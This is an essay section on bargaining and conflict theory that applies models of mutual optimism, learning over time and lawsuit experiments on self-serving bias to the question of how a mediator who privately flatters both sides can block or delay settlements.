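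They also doubt that Aumann's reasoning carries over from bets to wars. When Bob agrees to bet, Alice can infer that he has a high number, since he would have no reason to bet with a low one. A player with a high number would like to hide it, but in a crisis, strong and weak states alike want to look strong, as Fearon pointed out. So when B says it is ready to fight, A cannot tell whether B is confident or bluffing, and A's optimism may survive.

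A mediator who tells A that B will yield gives A a reason to disregard B's threats. Those threats might otherwise have led A to lower its estimate of the chance that B will yield.

### War without mutual optimism

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe their original model as a thought experiment meant to test the logic of mutual optimism, not to represent real conflicts. They replace it with models in which either side can start a war, so peace requires the consent of both. These models are closer to mediation, since a mediator cannot impose a deal or stop anyone from walking out. They conclude that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war in this setting.

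*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) gives an example in which each of two states is equally likely to have poison gas, gas masks but no gas, or neither, and does not know which its opponent has. The alternative to war is an equal split. A state with gas beats an unprotected state 90% of the time but beats a state with masks only 30% of the time. All other pairings are even. Averaged over the possible opponents, a state with gas and a state with masks each have about a 57% chance of winning. If war costs each side less than about 0.07, both would rather fight than split.

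Yet in the only equilibrium, states with gas attack and the rest do not. When two states with masks face each other, both are optimistic and there is no war. Masks are an advantage only against gas, and an opponent with gas will attack anyway. A state with masks can therefore choose between war and peace only when its opponent has no gas, and against those opponents its chances are merely even. But when a state with gas faces an unprotected state, there is war even though only one side is optimistic.

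Fey and Ramsay even describe a war between pessimists. Suppose that one state in three has a hidden vulnerability, which gives a sound opponent a 65% chance of winning, and that all other pairings are even. If war reduces each side's payoff by between 0.05 and 0.15, no state expects to do better by fighting than by splitting equally. Peace is one equilibrium, but in another, every sound state attacks because it expects every other sound state to attack. Its own decision then matters only if the opponent is vulnerable, and a vulnerable opponent is worth attacking. War breaks out eight times out of nine in this equilibrium, because it is avoided only when both states are vulnerable.

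In the general version of this model, if even one side might be optimistic, every equilibrium in which the states do not choose at random carries some risk of war. Flattering just one party may therefore be enough to prevent a deal. In the running example, a tilt of 0.15 for A alone still left room for a deal between 0.65 and 0.70. But if the mediator has proposed 0.6 and neither party will reopen the proposal, A rejects it.

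Fey and Ramsay compare the situation to shared offices where either of two students can turn on the light. If the light is on in some offices with only one student, the presence of two students cannot explain it. The comparison shows that one optimist can be enough, but not that a second makes no difference. Suppose that each student who comes in turns on the light half the time, independently of the other. Then the light is on 50% of the time in an office with one student and 75% of the time in an office with two. A cause can raise the risk of something without being necessary or sufficient for it, and the case against a flattering mediator depends only on that weaker claim.

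Fey and Ramsay's criticism of the rival model, in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), is more telling. They argue that Slantchev and Tarar's result is close to a tautology. A counts as optimistic at exactly the level of confidence at which it makes the risky offer, so the risk of war naturally coincides with A's optimism. They also think it strange to call B optimistic when B simply knows the true odds. And the exact match between optimism and war disappears if there is even a tiny chance that A is slightly stronger or weaker than B supposes. A slightly stronger A would want to demand slightly more, but if a weak B always accepted the larger demand, an ordinary A would make it too.

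Fey and Ramsay try several other definitions of mutual optimism, including estimates that add up to more than 1 and the absence of any settlement that both sides prefer to war. None of these definitions makes mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. In their account, wars happen because relatively strong states make larger demands to show their strength, and their opponents sometimes refuse. This can happen even when both states are almost completely pessimistic.

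They add that once A is optimistic enough to make the hard offer, further optimism makes war less likely. Only a strong B refuses that offer, so if the probability of a strong B falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk of war falls with it. This holds as long as A's belief matches how often B is really strong. Flattery changes A's belief without changing B, so it does not lower that risk.

Much of the disagreement is now about what counts as mutual optimism. Both pairs of theorists accept that rational parties with private information can end up fighting. The part of the 2007 theorem that survives is its central inference, that an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence about one's own chances. How much that inference protects the parties depends on what they know about the mediator.

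### Discounting a known flatterer

None of these papers considers a mediator, so applying them to one requires some further reasoning, again with hypothetical numbers.

The simplest case is a mediator that always adds the same amount. If A knows that the mediator overstates everyone's chances by 0.15, and A hears 0.75, then A subtracts 0.15 and gets the correct figure of 0.6. B does the same, and the flattery has no effect. If the parties subtract too little, only the remainder counts. Write *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> for the amounts they subtract. The condition for a deal to exist is then

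(*a* − *d*<sub>A</sub>) + (*b* − *d*<sub>B</sub>) ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>

With tilts of 0.15 each and total costs of 0.2, parties that trust the mediator have no bargaining range. If each subtracts 0.10 from the mediator's estimate, they recover half of the original range. A reputation for flattery can also do harm when the mediator is honest, since a party that subtracts 0.15 from an accurate estimate will settle for too little.

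Usually nobody knows the exact size of the tilt. Suppose it is 0.05 or 0.25 with equal probability, independently for each party, and each party subtracts the average of 0.15. Neither is too hopeful on average, but each is wrong by 0.1 in one direction or the other. When these errors are added to the ordinary ones described earlier, whose combined standard deviation was 0.1, the share of disputes with no possible deal rises from about 2% to about 14%. Flattery that varies unpredictably therefore prevents some deals even when people correct for it accurately on average.

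A mediator might also tell every party in every dispute that it is strong. A party that knows this learns nothing from the message, much as A learned nothing from B's announcements in Fearon's model. More generally, no policy of flattery can raise the average estimate of a party that understands the policy, because the party gains confidence when it hears "strong" but loses as much, on average, when it hears something else.

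But a correct average does not guarantee a deal. Suppose one party has a 0.9 chance of winning and the other 0.1. Each is equally likely to be the stronger, and only the mediator knows which one is. Fighting costs each side 0.1. The mediator always tells the stronger party that it is strong. It sometimes tells the weaker party the same, and otherwise tells it the truth. Neither party learns anything from the other's behaviour. The table compares parties who believe whatever they hear with parties who know how often the mediator flatters.

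| How often the weaker party hears "strong" | Correct estimate of one's own chance after hearing "strong" | No deal possible, trusting parties | No deal possible, parties who know the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.74 | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 0.56 | 75% | 0% |
| Always | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |

More flattery always leads to more failures when the parties trust the mediator. When they know the mediator's policy, failures rise at first but disappear once the weaker party hears "strong" more than 60% of the time, because the word no longer raises anyone's estimate by much. Flattery is therefore dangerous to these parties only when the mediator is candid often enough to be worth believing.

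When parties fully understand that the mediator flatters everyone, the flattery harms them by depriving them of information, not by inflating their hopes or preventing a deal. Each puts its chance of winning at 0.5, and they may well split the prize equally. The stronger party would have got 0.8 on average by fighting, even after subtracting the war's losses, so it has given up a lot because it lacked information the mediator had. If the parties had arrived with conflicting estimates of their own, a candid mediator might have reconciled them, whereas this one would have left the conflict as it was.

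### What private sessions hide

In the row of the table where the weaker party hears "strong" half the time, both parties hear it in half of all disputes, and each reasonably concludes that its chance is 0.63. Each then requires at least 0.53, so no division is acceptable to both. This happens because the mediator meets them privately and neither hears what the other was told. If the mediator had said the same things with both in the room, they would have seen that the messages contradicted each other and gone back to an estimate of 0.5. Any split that gave each of them at least 0.4 would then have been acceptable.

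The parties might still detect the flattery. If B refuses a reasonable offer, A can infer, as in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, that B has probably heard "strong" too, and lower its estimate. But Slantchev and Tarar's argument implies that B would also have a reason to refuse if it had heard "weak", since it might hope to pass for strong. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence than B's message would have been.

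It may not be enough for both parties to know that the mediator flatters people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. Private sessions can leave the parties like the students before anyone speaks, when each knows about the flattery but may think the other doesn't.

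Suppose that A's true chance is 0.6, that the mediator overstates each side's chance by 0.25 when talking to that side, and that both sides know this and correct for it. A will accept 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.7, so any figure in between would suit both. But if A thinks B believes the flattery, A will expect B to put its own chance at 0.65 and concede no more than 0.45. A may then decide that the talks are hopeless and leave, even though neither side believes the flattery.

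The worst case is that party A thinks the mediator flatters only party B. A then takes its own assessment as candid and attributes B's confidence to flattery. A therefore learns nothing about its own chances from B's willingness to fight, and the protection offered by Fey and Ramsay's argument is lost. Even a transcript of B's private session would not help, since A would read the praise in it as confirmation that the mediator flatters B. Slantchev and Tarar describe a similar deadlock outside the rationalist theory, in which a leader is convinced of his own superiority and thinks his opponent incapable of seeing it, so nothing she does will change his mind.

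Such beliefs violate the common prior. Fey and Ramsay count advice as part of the information that explains why two parties with a common prior disagree. That works if both parties agree on how the adviser behaves. Here each party trusts only its own session with the mediator, so they could disagree even if they had the same information. Fey and Ramsay accept that mutual optimism may lead to war when parties start from different beliefs in this way. The mistake is also easy to make, since experiments on litigation suggest that people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, if the mediator told two such parties that they were strong, each would put its own chances at 0.9 and think the other had been fooled.

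## Does optimism prevent a deal or only delay it?

Two parties who each trust their own advice and dismiss the other's can still negotiate again after a failed attempt. The calculations so far mostly treated failure as final, but what a party will accept today also depends on what it expects to get by waiting. The economist Muhamet Yildiz and others have studied bargaining over time between parties who openly hold different beliefs, which means dropping the assumption of a common prior. Fey and Ramsay consider this an unnecessary departure from convention. Smith and Stam (2006), whose model of war gives two nations different beliefs about who would win, reply that it is a useful way to study disagreement between rational actors.

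Yildiz shows, surprisingly, that two sides can reach a deal immediately when their optimism is sure to last, but may delay for a long time when each expects events to correct the other's optimism.

### Why lasting optimism can lead to a quick deal

Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), starts with two people who have two chances to divide a dollar. The dollar is worth 1 if they agree today, δ (the discount factor, a number below 1) if they agree tomorrow, and nothing after that. Tomorrow one of them will make a final offer, and the other must take it or get nothing, so whoever makes the offer keeps the whole dollar. Each is certain of being the one who makes it, so each expects δ from waiting and will accept nothing less today. If δ is more than one half, the two demands add up to more than a dollar and there is no deal today. At δ = 0.7, for example, each holds out for 0.7,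 and they settle tomorrow, when the dollar has lost 30% of its value and one of them gets none of it.

Now the same pair has four days to bargain. The dollar loses 30% of its remaining value each day, and each person is certain of making every offer. Whoever makes the offer on the last day takes everything, so on the third day both refuse to settle, just as before. On the second day, both foresee that deadlock and expect to win the whole dollar on the fourth day, but two days of delay make that worth only 0.49 to each. Their demands add up to less than 1, so they can settle on the second day, when the one who makes the offer gives up 0.49 and keeps 0.51. On the first day, the most that either can expect from waiting is therefore 0.51 tomorrow, which is worth 0.36 today. The two demands add up to about 0.71, so they settle at once.

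Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem generalises this example. Let *S*<sub>t</sub> be the sum of what the two parties expect to get if they reach date *t* without a deal, and let *y* be the amount by which their estimates of their own chances of making the offer add up to more than 1. On any date when they can agree,

*S*<sub>t</sub> = 1 + *y*(1 − δ*S*<sub>t+1</sub>)

The bracket is what the parties think they would save by settling now instead of at the next date, and whoever makes the offer takes all of it. If both expect a lot from the future, the bracket is small, so even a party that is extremely optimistic about making the offer expects to gain little from it. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and each party is certain that it will make every offer forever. *S* is then about 1.05, so each expects about 0.53 of the prize. Waiting a day for that is worth less than 0.48 to each, which adds up to less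 than the whole prize, so they settle immediately. Neither has much to gain by waiting, because each knows its opponent will be just as stubborn later.

Making offers represents bargaining power in general here. The theorem requires that neither side expects the other to change its mind, and that each knows how optimistic the other is. Private sessions with a mediator would hide that optimism. One of Yildiz's examples shows the problem. Suppose A is certain that A will make every offer and thinks B has probably accepted this, but the mediator has privately told B that B will make tomorrow's offer. With δ at 0.7, B expects to get 0.3 tomorrow, which is worth 0.21 today. A could settle now by offering 0.21. But if A thinks there is less than a 21% chance that B is this confident, A expects to do better by offering nothing, and B refuses.

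Ali (2006), in *Waiting to settle*, shows that extreme optimism can also cause delay, even in very long negotiations, when three or more parties must all agree. This happens if *y* is greater than 1/δ, which is impossible for two parties because their estimates add up to at most 2, so *y* is at most 1. Moderate optimism still leads to an immediate deal in long negotiations, and even extreme optimism causes almost no delay if the parties can make offers very frequently. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, similarly finds that lasting optimism can make two parties wait too long to divide a prize that may grow, but not if offers are frequent enough.

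### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimism can delay a deal if the parties can learn from events. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) supposes that A believes it has the stronger bargaining position. A must then also believe that events will probably show this, and that B will accept A's terms after seeing enough of them. B expects the same of A. If neither holds its opinion very firmly, both think the other will learn soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

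In his model, one party or the other has the upper hand in each round, and both revise their estimates as they observe more rounds. Suppose each initially expects to have the upper hand 80% of the time and gives this estimate as much weight as ten observed rounds. Their estimates then add up to 1.6, and after *t* rounds the sum exceeds 1 by 6/(*t* + 10), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose also that each round of delay shrinks the prize by 0.1%. The bounds in Yildiz's review *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010), which correct an algebraic mistake in the earlier paper, put the settlement between rounds 44 and 67. By then the parties have lost between 4% and 7% of the prize.

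The two sides still disagree when they settle. Their estimates add up to between 1.08 and 1.11, and it would take almost 6,000 rounds for the excess over 1 to become too small to cause any delay. They settle because another round would no longer change the other side's mind enough to make up for what they lose by waiting. If they had held the same opinions a hundred times more firmly, neither would have learned much from any single round, and they would have settled at once. The more patient they are, the longer they wait, because they lose less from each round of delay. Yildiz calculates that such a wait can use up about 17% of the prize.

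The settlement date does not depend on what happens in the meantime, and both parties know the date from the start. They can't settle earlier on the same terms, because they disagree about what the terms will be. In models of private information, by contrast, delay is possible but not certain, and some parties usually settle straight away.

Yildiz applies the model to mediation. A mediator's proposal may be close to what one party would have asked for, which in effect lets that party make the offer. He mentions the proposal the United States put to Israel and the Palestinians in December 2000. The parties may disagree about which of them the mediator favours, and they learn more about this from each new proposal. A mediator who sounded sympathetic in both private sessions could therefore lead each side to expect the next proposal to favour it, and so to reject the current one.

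### Deadlines and elections

A deadline can cause delay even if nobody expects to learn anything. Suppose each side thinks it has a 75% chance of having the upper hand on the last day, when the stronger party can take everything. Their expected shares add up to one and a half times whatever remains of the prize, so they will wait as long as at least two-thirds of the original prize will be left. This is the deadline effect, which lawyers call settling on the courthouse steps. If the parties are more optimistic still, the wait can waste almost half the prize. If they are as hopeful about tomorrow as about the last day, both would gain by letting tomorrow's stronger party take everything, since they would be making the same bet with less delay.

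Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, point out a weakness in this explanation. If the exact deadline is uncertain and bargaining power shifts from moment to moment, having it at any one moment is worth very little and the effect disappears. They therefore assume that bargaining power lasts until an important event shifts it. Optimistic parties then wait for events, such as elections, that will settle who is stronger for a long time. From 1947 to 1990, the US Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. Optimism is one possible reason, but politicians may also avoid deals that could hurt them with voters.

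### When a party can leave the table

In nearly all of these models, a side that rejects an offer can only wait for another, and it gets nothing if the talks never succeed. That may fairly describe two parties in a legislature, but a state can go to war and a plaintiff can go to trial.

In the earlier example, tilts of 0.15 each leave A expecting 0.65 from war and B expecting 0.45, for a total of 1.10. In the immediate agreement theorem, B's stubbornness lowered A's hopes because A needed B's consent to get anything. A can attack without B's consent, so A still expects 0.65 from war however stubborn B is. Yildiz himself notes that if each side is certain that by leaving tomorrow it could collect an amount worth more than half the prize today, they will not agree today, however many rounds remain. If the optimism persists, they eventually leave.

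The same paper considers a case in which only one side has an alternative and the two sides disagree about its value. If the talks can go on long enough, they end on the first day, though possibly because the side with the alternative walks out.

### Settlement, delay or trial

A lawsuit combines waiting with an outside option, because the parties can keep negotiating but a judge will decide if they don't settle. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models a lawsuit in which the plaintiff rates her chance of winning higher than the defendant does. At any time before the trial, decisive evidence, such as an internal memo or a surveillance tape, may turn up and show both sides what the judge will decide. They then settle at once. The plaintiff can drop the case at any time but cannot bring the trial forward.

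Suppose the award would be $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 in total. Keeping the case open costs them another $100 a day, and decisive evidence takes 100 days to appear on average. The parties share all costs equally and have equal bargaining power. Two thresholds then determine what they do if no evidence has turned up.

- If their estimates of the defendant's chance of losing differ by more than 20 percentage points, they go to trial, just as they would if they had only one chance to settle.
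- If the gap is between 10 and 20 points, they wait for evidence and settle on the day of the trial.
- If the gap is 10 points or less, they settle immediately.

The lower threshold comes from the cost of waiting. On average the parties would spend $10,000 waiting for the evidence (100 days at $100 a day), and evidence against the defendant would be worth $100,000 to the plaintiff. A gap of 15 points is therefore too small to cause a trial but large enough to make the parties wait for the evidence.

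Bargaining power affects when the parties settle. If the plaintiff makes 80% of the offers and the gap is 9 points, they wait until about 170 days before the trial, whether the trial is initially one year away or five. They wait because a strong plaintiff who obtained the evidence early could also claim part of what the defendant would save by ending the case early. Those savings shrink as the trial approaches, so the evidence becomes less worth waiting for. If the defendant is stronger and the trial is far off, the parties settle immediately unless the gap is very large.

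The prospect of evidence delays some settlements, but it also prevents trials. If the trial is 300 days away, there is a 95% chance that the evidence will turn up first, so even wildly optimistic parties will usually settle. This may help explain how strong optimism can coexist with few trials. Yildiz reports that Yasutora Watanabe fitted such a model to malpractice cases in Florida. The estimates imply that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% on average, while defendants put it at 30% and the true figure was about 50%. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting the model to the cases, not by asking the litigants, so the estimates may overstate optimism if something else was also delaying settlements.

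Other evidence is consistent with both delay and failure. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a study of Arizona civil cases in which 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself, although models of private information can also produce a rush of late settlements. In 6,405 Florida malpractice cases, unrealistic expectations made a settlement before trial less likely, according to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), a report on research by the economists Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang.

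### A mediator whom the parties consult repeatedly

None of these models includes a mediator who flatters both sides, but they suggest that the effect of such flattery would depend on which events lie ahead. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning a war is 0.8 if its untested missile works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Suppose the mediator now flatters only mildly, telling A that the missile is 60% likely to work and B that it is 40% likely, when the evidence supports an even chance. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.64, and B puts A's chance at 0.56. The difference of 0.08 is well below the total war cost of 0.2, so both sides would prefer many possible deals to war.

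Now suppose that A will test the missile in public next month, and that they will then split the prize, with A getting 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it fails. By waiting, A expects 0.64 and B expects 0.44. These add up to 1.08, so they will wait if the delay costs them less than 0.08 in total. With candid advice, their expectations would have added up to 1, and any cost of delay would have been a reason to settle now. Flattery too mild to cause a war can therefore still delay a deal, because it has to outweigh only the cost of waiting.

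The risk of delay is greatest just before a battle, a court ruling or a weapons inspection that each side expects to go its way. Flattery about a fact that will stay hidden gives the parties no such reason to wait, but if they are able to fight, it can still leave no deal that both prefer to fighting.

Much then depends on what the mediator says afterwards. If the missile fails and the mediator tells A frankly what this means, A lowers its demands and the two can settle, a month later than they would have without the flattery. But if the mediator tells A that the failure was a fluke, and tells B that it proves the missile useless, they still disagree and may decide to wait for another test. They could go on like this for a long time, since each expects the next event to change the other's mind, and the mediator keeps that from happening.

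A would have no reason to wait if it knew that B would never learn. In talks that neither side can leave, relentless flattery might lead to a quick deal if both sides knew about it, but private sessions make that knowledge unlikely. If the parties can fight, relentless flattery is worse than flattery that gives way to the facts, because no event will reopen the bargaining range.

The same applies once a war has begun. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) argues that opponents learn enough to make peace from both battles and the offers each side makes and rejects. In the paper's model, the offers are more informative than the battles. A mediator could undermine both sources by telling the loser of a battle that it was unlucky, and by telling a party whose offer was just refused that the other side is bluffing.

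## What do experiments with lawsuits show?

Watanabe had to infer what Florida's litigants believed from how their cases ended. Laboratory researchers can ask people what they believe, and can give both sides the same evidence so that private information can't explain a disagreement. The economists George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and Colin Camerer and the legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff did both in a series of experiments with a mock lawsuit, published from 1993 onwards. These experiments are the clearest evidence that optimism on both sides can cause talks to fail, although a later replication found a much smaller effect.

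### The accident case

The case comes from a real dispute in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students play the parties. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence, and each knows the other has read them. A judge has also read the file and chosen an award of $30,560, but the students don't know the figure. Before they negotiate, each student guesses the award and names a settlement that would be fair. As Landeo explains in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (2014), a guess within $5,000 of the award earns a bonus, and the opponent never sees the guess. The students therefore have an incentive to guess accurately and would gain nothing by bluffing.

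They then have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both submit sealed offers. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they never agree, the judge's award applies. The students play for small amounts of real money. According to Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the driver starts with $10, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1.

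McAdams (1998), who reviewed early experiments in law and economics, reports that in the 1993 study the motorcyclists' guesses of what the judge would award averaged $14,527 more than the drivers'. This is the expectation gap, the difference between the two parties' predictions of the result of an outside test, here the judge's decision. Their figures for a fair settlement differed by even more, $17,709.

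The researchers attributed these gaps to self-serving bias, the tendency to read the same evidence as favouring one's own side. The bias also appears in simpler situations. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study in which people learned that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and had to say what ten hours of the same work should earn. They said $35.24 on average if they had done the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 if someone else had.

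In the 1993 experiment, pairs with larger gaps were less likely to settle. That alone does not show that the gaps caused the failures. A stubborn person might both exaggerate the strength of their case and bargain hard, and correcting the exaggeration would then not make a settlement more likely.

### Learning one's role before or after reading

The next experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), dealt with this problem by varying when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and written down their guesses. Once the bargaining began, both groups had the same evidence and the same incentives.

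Among the pairs who knew their roles while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed only in the first group. Stubbornness can't explain this result, because there is no reason learning a role earlier would make anyone more stubborn by temperament. Autor adds that the timing of the roles no longer seems to affect settlement once the analysis accounts for the students' differing perceptions, as expected if the timing worked by changing what they believed.

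The bias seems to arise during reading. After the negotiation, the students rated the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side, and those who had known their role from the start disagreed more about which arguments mattered. Students who had already formed a neutral view apparently did not revise it much when they were given a stake in the outcome. The students knew they all had the same information, but unlike Fearon's fully rational parties, they still disagreed, and in a predictable direction.

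In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role in advance again made settlement less likely, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different hypotheses account for the results, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect they found. That verdict is generous, because the replication supports the explanation better than it supports the original effect size. The true effect is probably well below the 22 percentage points found in 1995.

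The bias is easier to reproduce than its effect on settlement. In Spamann's *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), 391 law students took randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. About 50% of those who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued against it and 40% of those who played the judge. Most students had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding some of them to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

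Spamann points out that a difference like this cannot show which side is wrong, since perhaps only one side's lawyers are biased. It also doesn't show that everybody is biased, because a 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. The first limitation hardly matters for predicting failed talks, because whether a deal is possible depends on the sum of the two sides' biases, not on how that sum is divided between them. The second matters more, because if the bias is concentrated in a minority, most pairs may settle easily while a few have no chance of settling.

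Spamann also doubts that "self-serving" is the right name. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) discusses experiments in which a role biased people's judgement even though they were told to be fair and objective. Spamann notes that such bias can outlast the role, when people no longer have a motive to favour one side. They may have built a coherent story out of the evidence and come to believe it. If so, a mediator could make a party more optimistic without praising it, by spending an hour in a private session helping it develop its arguments.

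### When more information makes things worse

In one experiment that McAdams reviews, giving both sides more evidence helped them settle. The "trial" was a draw of a coloured chip from an urn, and pairs settled more often when they could examine a larger sample of chips beforehand. But a sample of chips leaves far less room for interpretation than 27 pages of testimony. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran simulated labour negotiations in which a strike followed if the parties failed to settle. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides were more biased about what was fair, and background information about the dispute made the bias worse.

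Even a single number can have this effect. Landeo describes two experiments by Babcock and Greg Pogarsky on legal limits to damages. In the first, a plaintiff claimed $1 million and the law capped the award at $250,000. The cap ruled out the most extreme predictions, so the gap between the two sides' predictions narrowed and more pairs settled. In the second, the injuries were less serious and the cap was $1 million. This was well above what the claim was worth, so it should have made no difference, but the gap widened and fewer pairs settled. Babcock and Pogarsky attribute this to the parties adjusting their predictions towards the cap in a self-serving way. A mediator who mentions a large figure to both parties might therefore do some harm without flattering either, even if the figure is accurate.

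### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If optimism prevents settlements, reducing it should make them more common. Babcock and Loewenstein tried several ways to reduce optimism in the accident case. In one version, the students read a paragraph about self-serving bias and took a short comprehension test on it before making their predictions. Neither the expectation gap nor the settlement rate changed. Babcock and colleagues report that the students expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune to it. The warning may have given them an excuse to ignore their opponents' confidence.

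Writing an essay in favour of the opponent's case did no better. It made the students' predictions slightly worse and had no effect on settlement. Perhaps people who write out an opposing argument also think of ways to answer it.

Having people list the weaknesses of their own case was the treatment that worked. In the experiment, 98 MBA students bargained in 49 pairs for points towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students read that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. Each student then wrote a list of these weaknesses, which the other side did not see. The other 26 pairs went straight to the predictions and the bargaining.

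| | No list | Weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average expectation gap | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average rounds to settle (a failure counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, the 39 pairs that settled had an average gap of $6,562, and the 10 that failed to settle had an average gap of $41,800. The remaining gap of $4,676 among the pairs who wrote lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

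After writing the lists, the two sides still disagreed. The standard errors in the paper imply that the gap between their predictions varied at least as much from pair to pair as it did among students who didn't write lists. But the driver was now about as likely as the motorcyclist to predict the higher award, so many of the remaining disagreements made settlement easier instead of harder.

This is a large effect for such a simple treatment, but it rests on nine failures in one group and one in the other. In the instructions, motorcyclists were also told that awards are often lower than they expect, and drivers that awards are often higher, so some students may have moved their guesses in the suggested direction. The earlier warning about bias had no effect, which suggests that writing the list made the difference, but the experiment did not test a list without a warning. Spamann mentions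 one other treatment that eliminated the bias, in which people estimated the separate inputs to a probability calculation and then saw the result. Like the list, this treatment made people work through the evidence piece by piece.

### When the winner takes everything

How much harm a given bias does may depend on what a judge is allowed to decide. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) starts from the unusually high share of American will disputes that end up in court. In one county's records, a court had to resolve 40% of disputed wills, whereas fewer than 8% of other civil cases need a court to resolve them. In most civil cases a judge can choose an award between the two sides' positions, but in a dispute over a will the judge can only uphold or reject it.

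In their model, an all-or-nothing ruling magnifies the effect of overconfidence. Suppose each side thinks it has a 60% chance of having the stronger case. If the winner takes everything, each expects 60% of the money, for a total of 120%. If the judge instead divides the money according to the strength of the case, even a confident party expects many rulings to fall near the middle. In Andreoni and Madoff's example, each then expects 55%, for a total of 110%. The parties can settle only if their combined court costs would be at least 20% of the amount at stake under the first rule, or 10% under the second.

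Eighty undergraduates took part in an experiment to test this. They negotiated in pairs over a case in which a brother and sister dispute $400,000 from their mother's estate. The sister had moved in to look after their mother, who gave her a large sum shortly before dying, and the brother claims undue influence. Each pair had 15 minutes to negotiate in an online chatroom. Ten of 20 pairs settled when the judge could divide the money, compared with 5 of 20 when the judge had to award it all to one side. The students were about equally overconfident under both rules, so a difference in bias does not explain the result.

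The difference might be due to chance. Andreoni and Madoff report it as statistically significant, but in their simplest regression the effect is 25 percentage points, only about 1.7 times its standard error. The estimate rises to between 28 and 47 points when they account for how strongly each pair disagreed about the case. The theory is more convincing than the experiment. It implies that flattery is especially dangerous in disputes that can end only in total victory or total defeat.

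### Expectation gaps and legal costs

In theory, two parties can settle as long as their expectation gap is no larger than the costs they would save. The experiments only partly support this. Larger gaps went with more failures to settle, but changing the legal costs had no significant effect on settlement in the 1993 experiment, and McAdams notes that the urn experiment produced the same surprise. One explanation is that people want a settlement that seems fair, and judge fairness by the merits of the case, ignoring the cost of a trial. Consistent with this, the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement predicted failure slightly better than the gap between their guesses about the judge's decision. If this explanation is right, telling a party that its cause is just could prevent a deal even without changing its view of the odds.

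The sizes of the gaps do not fit a sharp threshold either. In the accident case, a pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them. Pairs that failed to settle in the 1997 experiment had an average gap of $41,800, and a pair with that gap still had a bargaining range when the talks began. After one failed round, a settlement could save only $40,000, which was less than the gap, so the range was gone. Optimists who open with ambitious demands may use up the savings that would have made a deal possible.

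The pairs arguing over the estate, by contrast, settled more often than the theory predicts. When the judge could divide the money, the brothers expected to get $245,000 on average, while the sisters expected the brothers to get $104,000. The $141,000 gap was about seven times the $20,000 in lawyers' fees that a settlement would have saved, but half the pairs settled. Perhaps they disliked the risk of going to court, or did not hold their predictions very firmly. The theory is better at predicting that optimism makes settlement less likely than at predicting how much optimism it takes for talks to fail.

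### Students and real negotiators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, and a failed negotiation cost them little. In the dispute over the estate, going to court reduced each student's pay by 30 cents. People might take more care over a decision that could ruin them, or they might become more attached to their own side. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla found in *Negotiation Impasses* (2021) that the tasks researchers use to study negotiation tend to push people towards agreement, so the failure rates reveal little about real courts, though the comparisons between groups are more informative.

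Experienced negotiators show signs of the same bias. Pennsylvania's teachers and school boards both refer to what comparable districts pay when they negotiate salaries. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked union and school board negotiators across the state which districts they considered comparable, and promised to keep the answers confidential. Each side chose districts that supported its own position. The researchers report that this bias was also linked to strikes. Autor warns that some of the answers may still have been strategic, and that something else about a district might cause both the disagreement and the strike.

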